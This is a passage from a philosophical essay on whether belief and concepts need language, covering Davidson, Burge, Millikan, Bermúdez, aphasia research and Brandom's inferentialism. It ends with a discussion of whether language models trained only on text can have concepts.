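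Ludwig tries to supply some. He argues that anything with beliefs also acts, so it must have beliefs about what its actions will bring about. It must therefore have the concept of an action, which involves the concepts of belief and desire. This does not seem to help much, because a dog could expect that scratching at the door will make someone open it without thinking of the scratching as something it does *because* of a belief.

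### Two meanings of "concept of belief"

Adina Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that the phrase "concept of belief" changes its meaning during the argument. It might mean what a child needs to pass the false-belief task, which many psychologists think children manage at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So in this sense a creature can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Other psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the concept does not require language. Roskies concludes that one of the two premises must be false.

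The phrase might instead mean only the understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. A believer might well need that understanding, but Roskies thinks infants and animals have it too, since they look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. She also considers an intermediate meaning, the ability to attribute states that represent the world to oneself and others, and thinks the argument fails on that meaning too. She concludes that the premises can all be true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

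Davidson could reasonably reply that infants who look longer at something unexpected might only be startled rather than surprised, so the experiments do not show that infants have the idea of a false belief. But this reply also makes his argument harder to complete, because the more surprise requires beyond a mismatch between what a creature expected and what it sees, the less obvious it is that every believer must be capable of it.

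A better reply is that Davidson means one concept throughout, that of being *incorrect*. Having it takes more than detecting a mismatch, but less than the understanding of other people that the false-belief task tests. Couto defends him in this way, using the example of young vervet monkeys, which often give an alarm call for the wrong thing and seem to improve because adults correct them. She argues that we cannot tell whether the monkeys recognise an error or simply adapt their behaviour. She also quotes Davidson's remark that toilet training a child or a dog is like fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. The repair changes how the bathtub works without giving it the concept of an error.

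A two-year-old who says "no, doggie" when her father calls a dog a cat may have this concept, even if she would fail the false-belief task. So Davidson can answer the charge that his key phrase changes its meaning. He still has to explain why a creature must have the idea of being incorrect before it can be incorrect. The watchers at the window know that the cat is in the maple, and they could call the dog mistaken whether or not it has any idea of a mistake. Davidson answers that, without a second creature, nothing determines what the dog's state is about, and therefore whether it is mistaken.

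### Triangulation

Davidson asks us to imagine someone bolted to the earth. She could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. If she could move, she could take a second sighting and work out the distance from the point where the two lines cross, as a surveyor does. He thinks that fixing what a thought is about works in a similar way, with a second creature in place of the second sighting, and he calls this triangulation.

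A single creature's reactions don't settle what it is reacting to. When a dog barks at a cat, the causes of the bark include the cat, the light it reflects, and the activity this light sets off in the dog's eyes and brain. It is also unclear what would count as the same cause again. If the dog barks at a squirrel too, we could say that it reacts to cats and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it reacts to small running animals and has made none. On Davidson's view, we pick out the cat because *we* react to the cat and group it with other cats.

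Davidson's example of a second creature starts with two people who already speak. One points at a bird and asks what it is, and the other answers that it is a cormorant. He thinks a child needs a similar arrangement to learn her first words. In a passage quoted by Couto, he describes a teacher who rewards the child for making a sound in situations that the teacher groups together. The child then makes the sound in situations that she herself groups together. Each of them reacts both to the situation and to the other's reactions. The bird is a cause of both their reactions, whereas the teacher does not react to the activity in the child's eyes. Davidson takes the child's word to be about the cause they share. If the child says "cormorant" when she sees a duck and the teacher corrects her, she has failed to meet a standard that does not depend on her alone.

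None of this yet requires language, since two dogs chasing one cat also react to the cat and to each other. Davidson still has to explain how a creature gets the *idea* of being right or wrong, and his explanation relies on speech. Suppose a friend looks at a duck and says, "There's a cormorant." She may use "cormorant" to mean duck, or she may know what the word means and have mistaken the duck for one. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson argues that anyone who interprets speech has to allow for both possibilities, and that we understand what a belief is only through its role in interpretation. People who disagree must also be thinking about the same thing. So to understand each other, the two friends need the idea of a world they share.

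This explains how language *could* give a creature the concept of belief, but Davidson needs the stronger claim that only language could. In "Rational Animals", he writes of this claim, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He says he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept, and he offers the comparison with being bolted to the earth in place of an argument. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) treats the stronger claim as one of two controversial premises in his case. The other is that a creature without the concept of objectivity has neither language nor thought.

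Ludwig suggests other uses for the idea of error. A creature could use it to correct its past beliefs when it gets new evidence, as Arthur seems to do with the metal. It could also explain the behaviour of an animal that never speaks, for instance by supposing that a dog barks up the wrong tree because it has a false belief. Roskies adds that two creatures could triangulate by acting together, without speaking.

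A Davidsonian can reply that disagreement requires something that one party accepts and the other rejects, and that acting together does not provide this. When one dog runs to the maple and the other stays at the oak, the second dog gets a new cue about where to run, but neither dog has denied anything. A sentence does provide something to accept or reject, which is a good reason to think that speech makes the idea of error much easier to acquire. But someone who finds her pocket empty also rejects something she used to accept, without anyone's help. Davidson would say she can do this only because she already has a language, but that is the claim he was trying to prove.

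Roskies also objects that a creature cannot triangulate with another unless it already takes the other to be part of an external world. Davidson answers that the child's first lessons only establish associations, and that she does not need the idea of an objective world to react to her teacher. But this leaves unclear how she gets from associations to the idea that a response can be right or wrong.

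### What is left for animals

On Couto's milder reading, Davidson never denies that animals think and argues only that we could never confirm that they do. She cites his remark in "Thought and Talk" that he has outlined a proposal and not an argument. But that remark is about a different idea, which Davidson sets aside, that to ascribe a belief to someone is to say what sentence they would utter if they spoke sincerely. In "Rational Animals", he says plainly that we can explain animals' behaviour in terms of beliefs while recognising that they do not have any. Couto's reading also fits badly with his assumption that an observer in favourable conditions can tell what a creature believes. If that is so, a dog could hardly have beliefs that nobody could ever detect.

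One could hold the gentler view without attributing it to Davidson, but Roskies gives a reason to doubt it. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although a person can have either without the other. Reasonable behaviour could similarly be evidence of belief without being proof.

Couto notes that Glock thinks Davidson's reflections point towards an intermediate position. On Glock's view, an animal can have the simple thoughts that it can express in its behaviour. The dog can show that it thinks the cat is up the oak by barking at the oak, and that it no longer thinks so by running to the maple. But it could not show that it hopes everyone is loved by someone, which is Davidson's example of a thought that is hard to attribute to a creature without speech. Wittgenstein draws a similar line when he remarks that a dog can expect a beating, but not a beating tomorrow. According to the teaching notes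 *Donald Davidson*, we can read "Rational Animals" as explaining and defending that remark, but the remark fits Glock's view better because it allows that the dog expects something.

Hurley takes a related view in *Making Sense of Animals*. She thinks animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular contexts, so we can often make sense of what they do only in patches, which she compares to an archipelago. Davidson holds that a creature can have the attitudes only as a matched set, though he allows for borderline cases. He would ask why a few isolated beliefs should count as being about *trees*. Glock can answer that the dog's concept of a tree is simpler than ours and that our word "tree" has implications that the dog's concept lacks.

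Davidson concedes that the difficulty of specifying the dog's beliefs shows only that there cannot be much thought without language. This is close to Glock's view, and it seems the better conclusion to draw from Malcolm's story. To go further, Davidson relies on a claim he admits he cannot prove.

### Learning to doubt

Even if a dog can believe that the cat is in the oak, it may be unable to doubt it. Doubting it means treating it as possibly false, which seems to require some grasp of the difference between what one believes and what is true. Davidson makes a similar point in *Externalisms* that sceptics who question whether we know anything about the world assume that beliefs are objectively true or false, because otherwise there would be nothing to doubt. The coin example therefore supports a conclusion about doubt better than one about belief. If the idea of a false belief could come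 only from language, then only speakers could doubt, even if other animals had beliefs. But this again depends on the claim about language, which Davidson could not prove.

Ludwig Wittgenstein approached doubt differently in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last year and a half of his life. He was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for certain that he had two hands, among other things. Wittgenstein agreed that Moore had no reason to doubt this, but thought that calling it knowledge misleadingly implied that Moore had looked into the matter. We never investigate most of what we are sure of. A child hears that someone climbed a mountain many years ago and believes it. She learns only much later that some people are unreliable, and she never asks whether the mountain existed back then.

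Wittgenstein thinks children learn by believing adults, and doubt comes afterwards. He imagines a pupil who keeps interrupting a lesson to ask whether things really exist or what the words mean. The teacher is right to grow impatient, because the pupil has not yet learned how to ask questions.

Doubt normally needs grounds, and it also requires the doubter to take other things for granted. A woman who doubts that the cat is in the oak might check whether the branches are moving. While she looks, she does not doubt that there is an oak, that cats do not dissolve into the air, or that "oak" is the word for that kind of tree. If she doubted everything, including what her words meant, she could not say what she was doubting. Wittgenstein compares the things we take for granted to the hinges on which a door turns.

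Like Wittgenstein, Davidson thinks that we can be wrong about something only against a large background, but he means a background of *true* beliefs. Wittgenstein requires only that the background stand fast, meaning that we don't question it, so his argument does not show that it is true. Davidson also holds that a child has no beliefs until she has the idea that a belief can be false, whereas Wittgenstein thinks a child believes what adults tell her before she can doubt it. Davidson could reply that her early trust is not yet belief, but that is awkward to say of a small child who hears that there is milk in the fridge and goes to get some.

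If Wittgenstein is right, doubt cannot be the first thing a creature learns, and no creature can doubt everything at once. This does not show that doubt needs language. His examples mostly involve speakers, and a child certainly needs to understand speech before she can ask whether a speaker is reliable. But a dog that stops barking and sniffs the ground also takes almost everything for granted while it seems to check one thing. To call this doubt, we would need some reason to think that the dog is treating it as possibly false that the cat is in the oak, rather than just searching for the cat, and Wittgenstein's comparison with hinges does not give us one.

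## The view that thought about the world comes before language

Davidson held that a creature has no beliefs about the world until it has the idea of an objective world, one that is the way it is whatever anyone thinks. Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that this gets the order wrong. He thinks a creature can represent objective things without having any idea of objectivity, and that many animals do so just by looking around them.

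Burge starts by distinguishing perception from mere sensation. An amoeba is sensitive to light, and we can explain its behavior by describing the light and how the amoeba reacts to it. Burge thinks this kind of explanation fails for mammalian vision. The light that reaches an eye is compatible with countless arrangements of objects, yet the animal sees just one of them. Psychologists explain this partly by perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same even though its effect on the senses changes a great deal. For example, a plate still looks round from the side, and a white wall still looks white at dusk.

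Size constancy shows how this works. Suppose a cat 30 centimetres tall is running away from a dog. The size of its image in the dog's eye depends on the angle the cat takes up in the dog's field of view, which is roughly the cat's height divided by its distance. At three metres the angle is 0.1 radians, or a little under six degrees, and at six metres it is half that. The dog can't work out the cat's size from the angle alone, because an animal 60 centimetres tall at six metres would take up the same angle as the cat at three. But its visual system also has information about distance, such as the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. Multiplying the angle by the distance gives 30 centimetres in both positions. Real visual systems are messier, but they combine information in a similar way.

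The same process can produce an error. If the distance signal puts the cat at six metres when it is really at three, the cat will look 60 centimetres tall. Something similar happens when people look through the peephole of an Ames room. The room looks rectangular, but one of the far corners is much further away than the other, so a person standing in that corner looks tiny.

The dog's perception can therefore be right or wrong about the cat's size, not just the size of the image in the dog's eye. According to Burge, the dog doesn't have to think about this difference. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says that Burge compares visual processing to the solar system, which obeys Kepler's laws without representing them. Visual processing likewise follows principles that neither the animal nor its visual system represents.

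### What constancies answer

Davidson thought it took a second creature to settle whether a barking dog is reacting to the cat, to the light or to the activity in its own eyes. Size constancy suggests that one creature may be enough. As the cat runs off, the light and the activity in the dog's eyes change, but the size the dog perceives stays the same, so it seems to be the cat's size. Size constancy does not settle what the dog would count as another cat, since a squirrel has a size too. Burge adds that biologists can narrow down what an animal perceives by looking at what matters to it when it eats, mates or flees.

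He also gives a fairly short list of what vision represents: shape, colour, position, texture and motion, and perhaps a few kinds of thing such as food and danger. On this account, Malcolm's dog sees something tall and rough a certain distance away, and probably does not see it *as* an oak. The reviewer complains that the list is too short for people, because it implies that we don't strictly see a baseball bat, but see its shape and colour and then form the belief that a bat is there. The short list is an advantage in the dog's case, because it gives a fairly definite answer about how the dog takes the tree.

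However, none of this shows that the dog believes anything. Burge says that perception singles out a particular thing and attributes properties to it, but that its content isn't propositional. He also denies that perception uses concepts, because we can apply a concept when nothing of the kind is in view, as when we think that cats are mammals. So Davidson could accept the whole account of constancies and still deny that dogs have beliefs, though he would have to give up the claim that a creature needs the concept of objectivity to represent an objective world. The reviewer thinks Burge is right to reject that claim but unfair to Davidson. Burge describes triangulation as though it required two people already talking to each other, whereas Davidson presents it as a situation that exists before language and makes language possible.

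Other critics doubt that constancies mark the sharp boundary Burge wants. Salmon find their way back to the stream where they hatched partly by smell. Burge denies that they perceive the stream by smell, because their sense of smell does not seem to fix both direction and distance. The reviewer replies that salmon recognise one odour in a changing mixture, which seems to be another kind of constancy. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, goes further and argues that Burge hasn't secured the distinction between perception and sensation at all. That would be a serious problem for Burge, but a blurred boundary between perception and sensation is not a reason to think that representing the world begins only with language.

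### Functions and mistakes

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan had already developed a theory of content that does not need a sharp boundary. It starts from biological function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops pumping fails at that function even if nobody finds out. On this theory, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. It can fail at its function too, so it can be wrong without anyone judging it wrong.

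In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske discusses bacteria that have tiny magnets inside them. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they can swim up into that water and die.

It is hard to say what has gone wrong for these bacteria. If the function of their magnets is to track the surrounding magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly, but if it is to track oxygen-free water, they misrepresented where it was. Dretske thought that such a simple organism does not settle the question, and he looked for clear cases of misrepresentation in creatures that can learn new signs of the same thing. Millikan answers the question in "Biosemantics" (1989) by asking what must be true for the rest of the organism to benefit from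 using the magnets' state. Swimming where the magnets point helps the bacterium only if there is oxygen-free water in that direction, so on her view the state represents where that water is.

We can apply her answer to Malcolm's dog. Rushing to a tree would have benefited the dog's ancestors only if their prey was there. The state that sends the dog to the oak therefore represents the cat as being in the oak, and it is false because the cat is in the maple. The state can be false even if the dog has no concept of falsity.

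Burge rejects the theory because he thinks that accuracy and usefulness differ. He imagines an animal whose predator alarm goes off too often. If the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile, the false alarms are good for it even though they are false. Millikan could reply that an alarm is false when there is no predator, even if it does some good, because predators are the reason the animal's ancestors evolved to flee. This seems right for an occasional lucky mistake, but it would be less convincing if exercise became the main reason the alarm survived, though the alarm might then no longer be about predators. Burge also disagrees with Millikan about the bacteria, because he thinks we can explain what they do without saying that they represent anything.

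### Bermúdez on thinking about thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez takes a middle position in *Thinking without Words* (2003), where he argues that animals and infants can think but cannot think about their own thoughts. According to a review of the book, he suggests that we can identify an animal's belief by asking what would have to be true for its associated desires to be satisfied. On this approach, a dog that barks up an oak because it wants to reach a cat believes that the cat is in the oak, since barking there would help only if the cat were in it.

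Bermúdez holds that thinking about a thought, which he calls intentional ascent, requires words. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, Bermúdez (2026) includes in this attributing beliefs to other people, having desires about one's own desires, and checking whether one's evidence supports what one thinks. If he is right, the dog may be able to believe that the cat is in the oak, but it cannot doubt this as the watcher can, because treating a thought as possibly false requires thinking about the thought.

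*Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) sets out his argument in detail. When we consciously examine a thought, we must be conscious of something that represents it, and this representation must show how the thought is put together. Bermúdez thinks a mental image cannot do this, because an image of a cat in a tree fits the thought that the cat has left the ground as well as the thought that the cat is in the tree. Some philosophers hold that the brain has its own system of sentence-like symbols, called the language of thought, but we are not conscious of these symbols. Bermúdez concludes that we need the sentences of a natural language such as English. We usually say them silently in inner speech, but we can also say them aloud or write them down.

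Bermúdez thinks the same limit applies to logical words such as "not". On his view, thinking that the cat is *not* in the oak means thinking about how the truth of one thought is related to the truth of another. Yet a dog that finds no scent on one path may at once run down the other, as though it had reasoned that the cat took one of the two paths and did not take the first. He calls this proto-logic. The dog could manage it by treating the cat as absent from one path and present on the other, without thinking about any thoughts.

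The weakest step is the claim that we can examine a thought only if we can see its structure. This is plausible when someone is checking an argument, because whether a conclusion follows depends on how the premises are put together. But the watcher may simply have a sudden feeling that she is wrong about the cat. To examine her thought, she seems to need only to single it out and wonder whether it is true. Bernués and Jorba make the related point that people who report having thoughts without words or images can refer to one of these experiences as "this thought" and go on to describe it.

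Bernués and Jorba also collect experiments in which people reason while something occupies their inner speech. Evans and Brooks had people judge whether conclusions followed from premises while counting aloud over and over. They did no worse than others and were faster. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus had adults watch silent cartoons while repeating a stream of words they heard through headphones, then choose the more plausible of two endings. Repeating the words made their performance worse in general but did not stop them from working out what the characters believed.

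These results make it unlikely that each conscious thought about a thought needs a silent sentence. But the problems that Evans and Brooks used were themselves sentences, and Bermúdez allows that the sentence can be written or spoken instead. Everyone in both experiments could speak a language, too. So the experiments are stronger evidence against a special role for inner speech than against his claim about language.

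Bermúdez replies that apparent counterexamples may involve something more primitive than thinking about thoughts. An animal might keep track of what another animal can see without representing what that other animal believes. This distinction is reasonable, and it matters for experiments on uncertainty in animals. But he needs a way to recognise the primitive version that doesn't depend on whether the creature can talk. Otherwise, no success by a creature without language could count against his view.

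### Reasoning without grammar

Aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, makes it possible to test adults who can hardly use sentences. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three could still match most single words to pictures. But when they heard "The man killed the lion", they did no better than chance at choosing between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man.

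The researchers gave them arithmetic problems, which also depend on structure. In subtraction, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles, much as the two sentences about the lion contain the same words. Brackets group numbers somewhat as grammar groups words into phrases.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives about 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
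| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction with the larger number first or second (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Calculations with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made a fair number of mistakes with the brackets, but they rarely ignored them and worked from left to right. They could also keep producing new numbers between two whole numbers. When S.O., a former university professor, had to write ever larger numbers below 3, he wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then began changing the last digit. He had more trouble with multiplication and division, scoring 13 and 11 out of 20.

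The men cannot have solved the sums by relying on the grammar of English sentences, because they had so little grammar left. They probably did not rely on number words either, since S.A. and S.O. often had trouble with them but handled digits well. But digits are symbols that people invent and teach, so the men were still using public symbols to do exact arithmetic.

Arithmetic doesn't test Bermúdez's claim very directly, because someone can subtract without thinking about a thought. Apperly and colleagues, in *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning*, describe a better test. Their patient, PH, had severely impaired grammar and struggled even with sentences that contain one clause inside another, such as "She thinks that the cat is in the oak." Yet PH did almost perfectly on false-belief tasks, including a nonverbal second-order task, which required reasoning about what one person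 thinks another believes.

According to Bernués and Jorba, Bermúdez himself has treated false-belief tasks as cases of attributing thoughts to other people. He could answer that PH still had enough language to hold a few simple words in mind. But he thought that we need sentences because their grammar displays the structure of a thought, and PH had great difficulty with grammar. He could also say that PH relied on a more primitive ability, such as keeping track of what people had seen. This explanation is possible but less plausible for the second-order task.

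Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review these cases and others in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They report that some people with severe aphasia can solve logical problems, reason about causes, plan, find their way around and work out what others believe. They also review brain-imaging studies of healthy adults, in which researchers find the areas of a person's brain that respond strongly to language, then measure activity in those areas while the person does something else. The areas are largely inactive when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about other people's minds. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, at least in mature brains, though they accept that future work could find an exception.

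Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes the evidence from these patients to support an inner language of thought, distinct from natural languages such as English. The evidence also fits other theories on which the brain represents things without a natural language. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the conclusion of Fedorenko and colleagues altogether and holds that language creates thoughts. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how people who have lost so much language still reason so well.

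### The patients had learned a language first

The aphasia evidence cannot show whether people need language to develop these abilities in the first place. S.A., S.O. and P.R. had spoken for decades before they fell ill, and language may have given them abilities that they later kept without it. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that number words, and perhaps grammar, may help children learn mathematics even if adults no longer need them to calculate.

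The limit matters a great deal for McDowell and Davidson. McDowell says that people come to respond to reasons by learning a language, and Davidson says that a creature gets the concept of belief by communicating. Neither claim implies that an adult who loses her grammar will also lose her beliefs. Bermúdez, however, thinks that a person needs a sentence to hold a thought in view while examining it. So the evidence from aphasia counts more against his moderate position than against the more extreme view that animals have no thoughts at all.

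Fedorenko and colleagues also discuss people who did not learn a language at the usual age. Some deaf children of hearing parents have little or no language, sometimes for years, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues say this deprivation does real harm and delays some kinds of reasoning, but people who have gone through it can still learn mathematics, reason about how things are related, follow chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world.

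This is better evidence about whether thought can develop without language, but it does not settle the question. Many of these children invent gestures to communicate with their families, and Davidson could count those gestures as a simple language. People in this position may also learn much of what they know after they encounter signing or speech. The evidence makes it hard to believe that a child needs ordinary speech or an established sign language before she can think about anything, but it does not show what she could think if nobody ever communicated with her.

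### Content and responsibility

Someone on McDowell's side could accept everything said about constancies and functions and still say that they leave out what matters. We can ask the watcher why she thinks the cat is in the maple and criticise her if she has no good reason, but we cannot ask a bacterium to justify swimming upwards. On this view, a creature's tracking can fail without the creature having made a judgement that it is responsible for.

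In *‘Belief’ and Belief*, Marcus describes two men who stay back from the edge of a cliff although they would love to see the view. One is convinced that the fence will hold but has a fear of falling that he knows is irrational. The other believes that the fence will hold but isn't sure, and stays back because he recognises that his evidence is weak. Marcus argues that only a rational creature can be in the second man's state. He also holds, like Boyle, that reason transforms the mind, so that the word "belief" usually refers to something different in animals and in adult humans, even when no such uncertainty is involved.

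The example shows that hesitation can involve more than reacting to danger, and that an observer may not be able to see the difference. But most mistakes are not like the second man's caution. We also say that someone believed a gun was empty when she was completely sure it was, but was wrong. The dog at the oak is more like her, since it acts as though it knew where the cat was. Marcus can insist that her belief, unlike the dog's state, is answerable to reasons, but this doesn't show that the dog's state has no content.

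Responsibility for judgements also seems to require that there already be some content, since a child can learn from being corrected about an animal only if she already perceives it. McDowell accepts that dogs perceive cats, so he needs to explain what makes their perception a perception of a cat rather than of light. He can hardly appeal to the dog's responsibility for its judgements, but he could appeal to constancies or functions.

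He would be right that this does not make the dog's perception a belief. A belief, unlike the look of the Müller-Lyer lines, can change when the believer learns more. So if the dog has a belief about the cat, it should be able to change its mind when it gets new evidence. A dog that runs to the maple after seeing the cat there might be doing this in a simple way, even if it never thinks about its earlier belief.

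## The view that mastering a language is enough for concepts

Burge and Bermúdez start from perception and ask what language adds to it, whereas Wilfrid Sellars, from whom McDowell took the idea of the space of reasons, started from language. He thought that a creature needs words to be aware of something *as* red or *as* a tree. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, he held that awareness of any property, relation or fact is "a thoroughly linguistic affair". On this view, a child cannot learn the word "red" by first noticing the property and then labelling it. Sellars accepted that babies have sensations and respond differently to different colours, but he did not count this as awareness of anything as red.

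The view so far is only that language is necessary for concepts. If having a concept is the same as having mastered a word, then language is also sufficient. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, finds this idea in Sellars and in two philosophers Sellars influenced, McDowell and Robert Brandom. Temple rejects it because he wants to explain how human reason grows out of abilities we share with infants and other animals. People who accept it can still disagree about what mastering a word involves, and McDowell, for one, thinks our concepts must also be at work in experience.

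Sellars distinguished three kinds of transition in the use of language. When a speaker looks at a red ball and says "The ball is red", she enters language from perception. When she then says "So it's coloured", she goes from one sentence to another. When she says "I'll throw it to you now" and throws it, she leaves language for action. Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, notes that Sellars counted only the second kind as moves in the strict sense. A move in a game takes a player from one position to another, and having a red sensation is not a position in the game.

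### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom built these ideas into a theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as any person, but responding reliably doesn't require understanding, since iron responds reliably to damp by rusting. The parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its squawk. A speaker who calls a ball red knows that it is coloured and that it isn't green, and she will accept that it is red if told that it is scarlet.

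This theory is called inferentialism. *Elenchus* (2026) summarises it as the view that the meaning of a sentence is its inferential role, which covers what implies it, what it implies and what it rules out. Most of these inferences depend on what the words mean rather than on logical form, as when we infer "The streets will be wet" from "It is raining". Brandom, following Sellars, calls such inferences material. In his lecture slides *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) still describes his project as understanding the kind of content that sentences get from their roles as premises and conclusions.

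On this view, a child with twenty words who accepts that a dog is not a cat has begun to grasp both concepts, even if she can say little else about either animal. Brandom does not rule out machines having concepts. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) reports his claim that a system that only responds reliably could become rational by using its abilities in more complex ways, so that it draws inferences.

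### Keeping score

Brandom thinks that inferential roles come from a social practice, even though a person could draw inferences alone. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, which others can ask the speaker to defend and to which she may not be entitled. Each person in a conversation keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Suppose Ruth looks out of the window and tells Tom that Felix, the neighbour's cat, is in the maple. Then Ana calls from next door to say that she is feeding Felix in her kitchen. Ruth looks again and says that the cat in the tree must be a different one. Tom might keep score on Ruth like this:

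| What happens | What Ruth is committed to | Whether she is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says Felix is in the maple | Felix is in the maple, so he is outdoors and not in the oak | Yes, because she can see the tree |
| Ana says Felix is in her kitchen | The same as before | Not until she deals with what Ana said |
| Ruth says it must be another cat | A cat is in the maple, but it isn't Felix | Yes, as far as Tom can tell |

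Ana's claim threatens Ruth's entitlement to her own claim, but not her commitment to it, because people remain committed to what they have said until they take it back. Brandom defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. After Ruth's first remark, Tom could have told someone else that Felix was in the maple and, if challenged, referred them to Ruth. Once she withdraws the claim, he can no longer rely on her.

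Two people can also keep different scores on the same speaker without either being mistaken. Tom knows that the maple is the oldest tree in the street, so he counts Ruth as committed to there being a cat in the oldest tree in the street, although she might deny it if asked. Brandom uses this to explain *de re* reports, which identify what a belief is about without capturing how the believer thinks of it. In making one, Tom uses his own commitments to say what Ruth's claim is about. This is how Brandom explains aboutness in terms of inference, and it works only if the scorekeeper has commitments of his own.

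### Three versions of inferentialism

Brandom distinguishes weak, strong and hyper-inferentialism. Weak inferentialism holds that nothing has conceptual content unless it has an inferential role. Most philosophers could accept this, since it allows that concepts also require other things, such as perception. Strong inferentialism holds that an inferential role is enough for conceptual content, but it counts the steps from perception to sentences and from sentences to action as part of that role. Hyper-inferentialism holds that inferences between sentences are enough by themselves.

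The choice among these views matters a great deal for a system trained on text alone. Such a system is the reverse of the parrot, since it can infer "red" from "scarlet" and "not green" from "red" but has never called anything red because it saw the thing. Weak inferentialism gives no reason to think that it has the concept of red. Strong inferentialism implies that it lacks part of what the concept requires. Only hyper-inferentialism implies that text could in principle supply all of it.

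Brandom says he is a strong inferentialist, and nearly all his readers agree. Simonelli argues that Brandom's theory is really hyper-inferentialist, and that this is a good thing because strong inferentialism is circular. The strong version explains the meaning of "red" partly by a rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red". To know when the rule applies, we already have to know what it is for a ball to be red, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

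A strong inferentialist might try to restate the rule in terms of wavelengths of light, but many different mixtures of wavelengths look red, and it is hard to say what they have in common without mentioning how they look. She might instead accept the circle and stop trying to explain our concepts from outside. According to PhilPeople's summary of another paper by Simonelli, McDowell has recommended this modesty throughout his career. The position is reasonable, but it gives up an ambition that made inferentialism attractive.

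Simonelli instead treats perception as something that sentences are about. From "The ball is in front of Ruth", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", we can infer "Ruth sees that the ball is red". A text-only system could learn this inference, which connects being red with being seen. But Ruth herself has to notice the red ball in front of her, and if nobody has told her about it, she can't do that by inference from other sentences. Simonelli separates questions about knowledge from questions about meaning, so he can answer that this ability concerns how Ruth knows about the ball rather than what "red" means. Whether that answer is convincing depends on whether someone who could never tell red things from green ones by looking could still have the whole concept of red.

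David Chalmers thinks that mastering a language is not enough to master every concept fully. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he imagines a thinker whose only input is language. He finds it plausible that it could acquire many concepts, including those of water and of a particular person such as Obama, but he thinks it could not fully master the concept of red. He says much the same of concepts of bodily action and, less confidently, of spatial concepts. This seems the most natural view of red. A person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, and it would be strange to say either that she has no concept of red or that she is missing nothing.

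If a text-only system also lacks spatial concepts, the gap in its understanding is much larger, because it would not fully understand "The cat is behind the tree". But many current systems take in images and can act through software tools, so they have some links from perception to language and from language to action. A strong inferentialist who wants to deny that these systems have concepts will need another reason.

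### Learning inferential roles from text

In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), Simonelli applies his view to language models. Sapience is Brandom's word for conceptual understanding, and sentience is the kind of conscious awareness that animals have. According to PhilPeople, Simonelli argues that to have a concept is to master the inferential role of an expression, and that training on linguistic data is in principle enough for this. If so, a system could have concepts without sensing anything.

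Text could help a network learn a word's role in reasoning, because people write down their reasons, object to each other's claims and point out contradictions. A network that has to predict how "The ball is scarlet, so it can't be" continues will do better if its weights reflect which colours exclude which. But a network can also predict familiar sentences well without mastering the role, by picking up which words tend to occur together. Unfamiliar combinations of claims would be a better test, and the result could differ from one concept to another. Simonelli's argument shows what training could achieve "in principle", not what it has achieved.

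Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, compare Brandom's theory with the design of the transformer. Besides inference, they discuss two devices that Brandom uses to explain how parts of sentences contribute to inferences. One is substitution, such as replacing "Benjamin Franklin" with "the first postmaster general" to see which inferences still hold. The other is anaphora, in which a word such as "it" refers back to an earlier expression. They argue that both devices fit the way transformers process language, but leave open whether models have concepts.

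They also argue against explaining models' language in terms of truth conditions. They say that truth, for a model, is relative to its training data, so this explanation would imply that the model produces language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. This argument is weak because some philosophers accept that conclusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend it in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* and reject the suggestion that conceptual roles could supply the missing meaning.

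One could also grant models less than full meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates whether models have inferential semantics from whether their words refer to anything. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, but an inferentialist can't easily do so. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that if a sentence's meaning is its inferential role, then whoever understands the role should also understand what the sentence refers to and when it is true.

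### Rules and regularities

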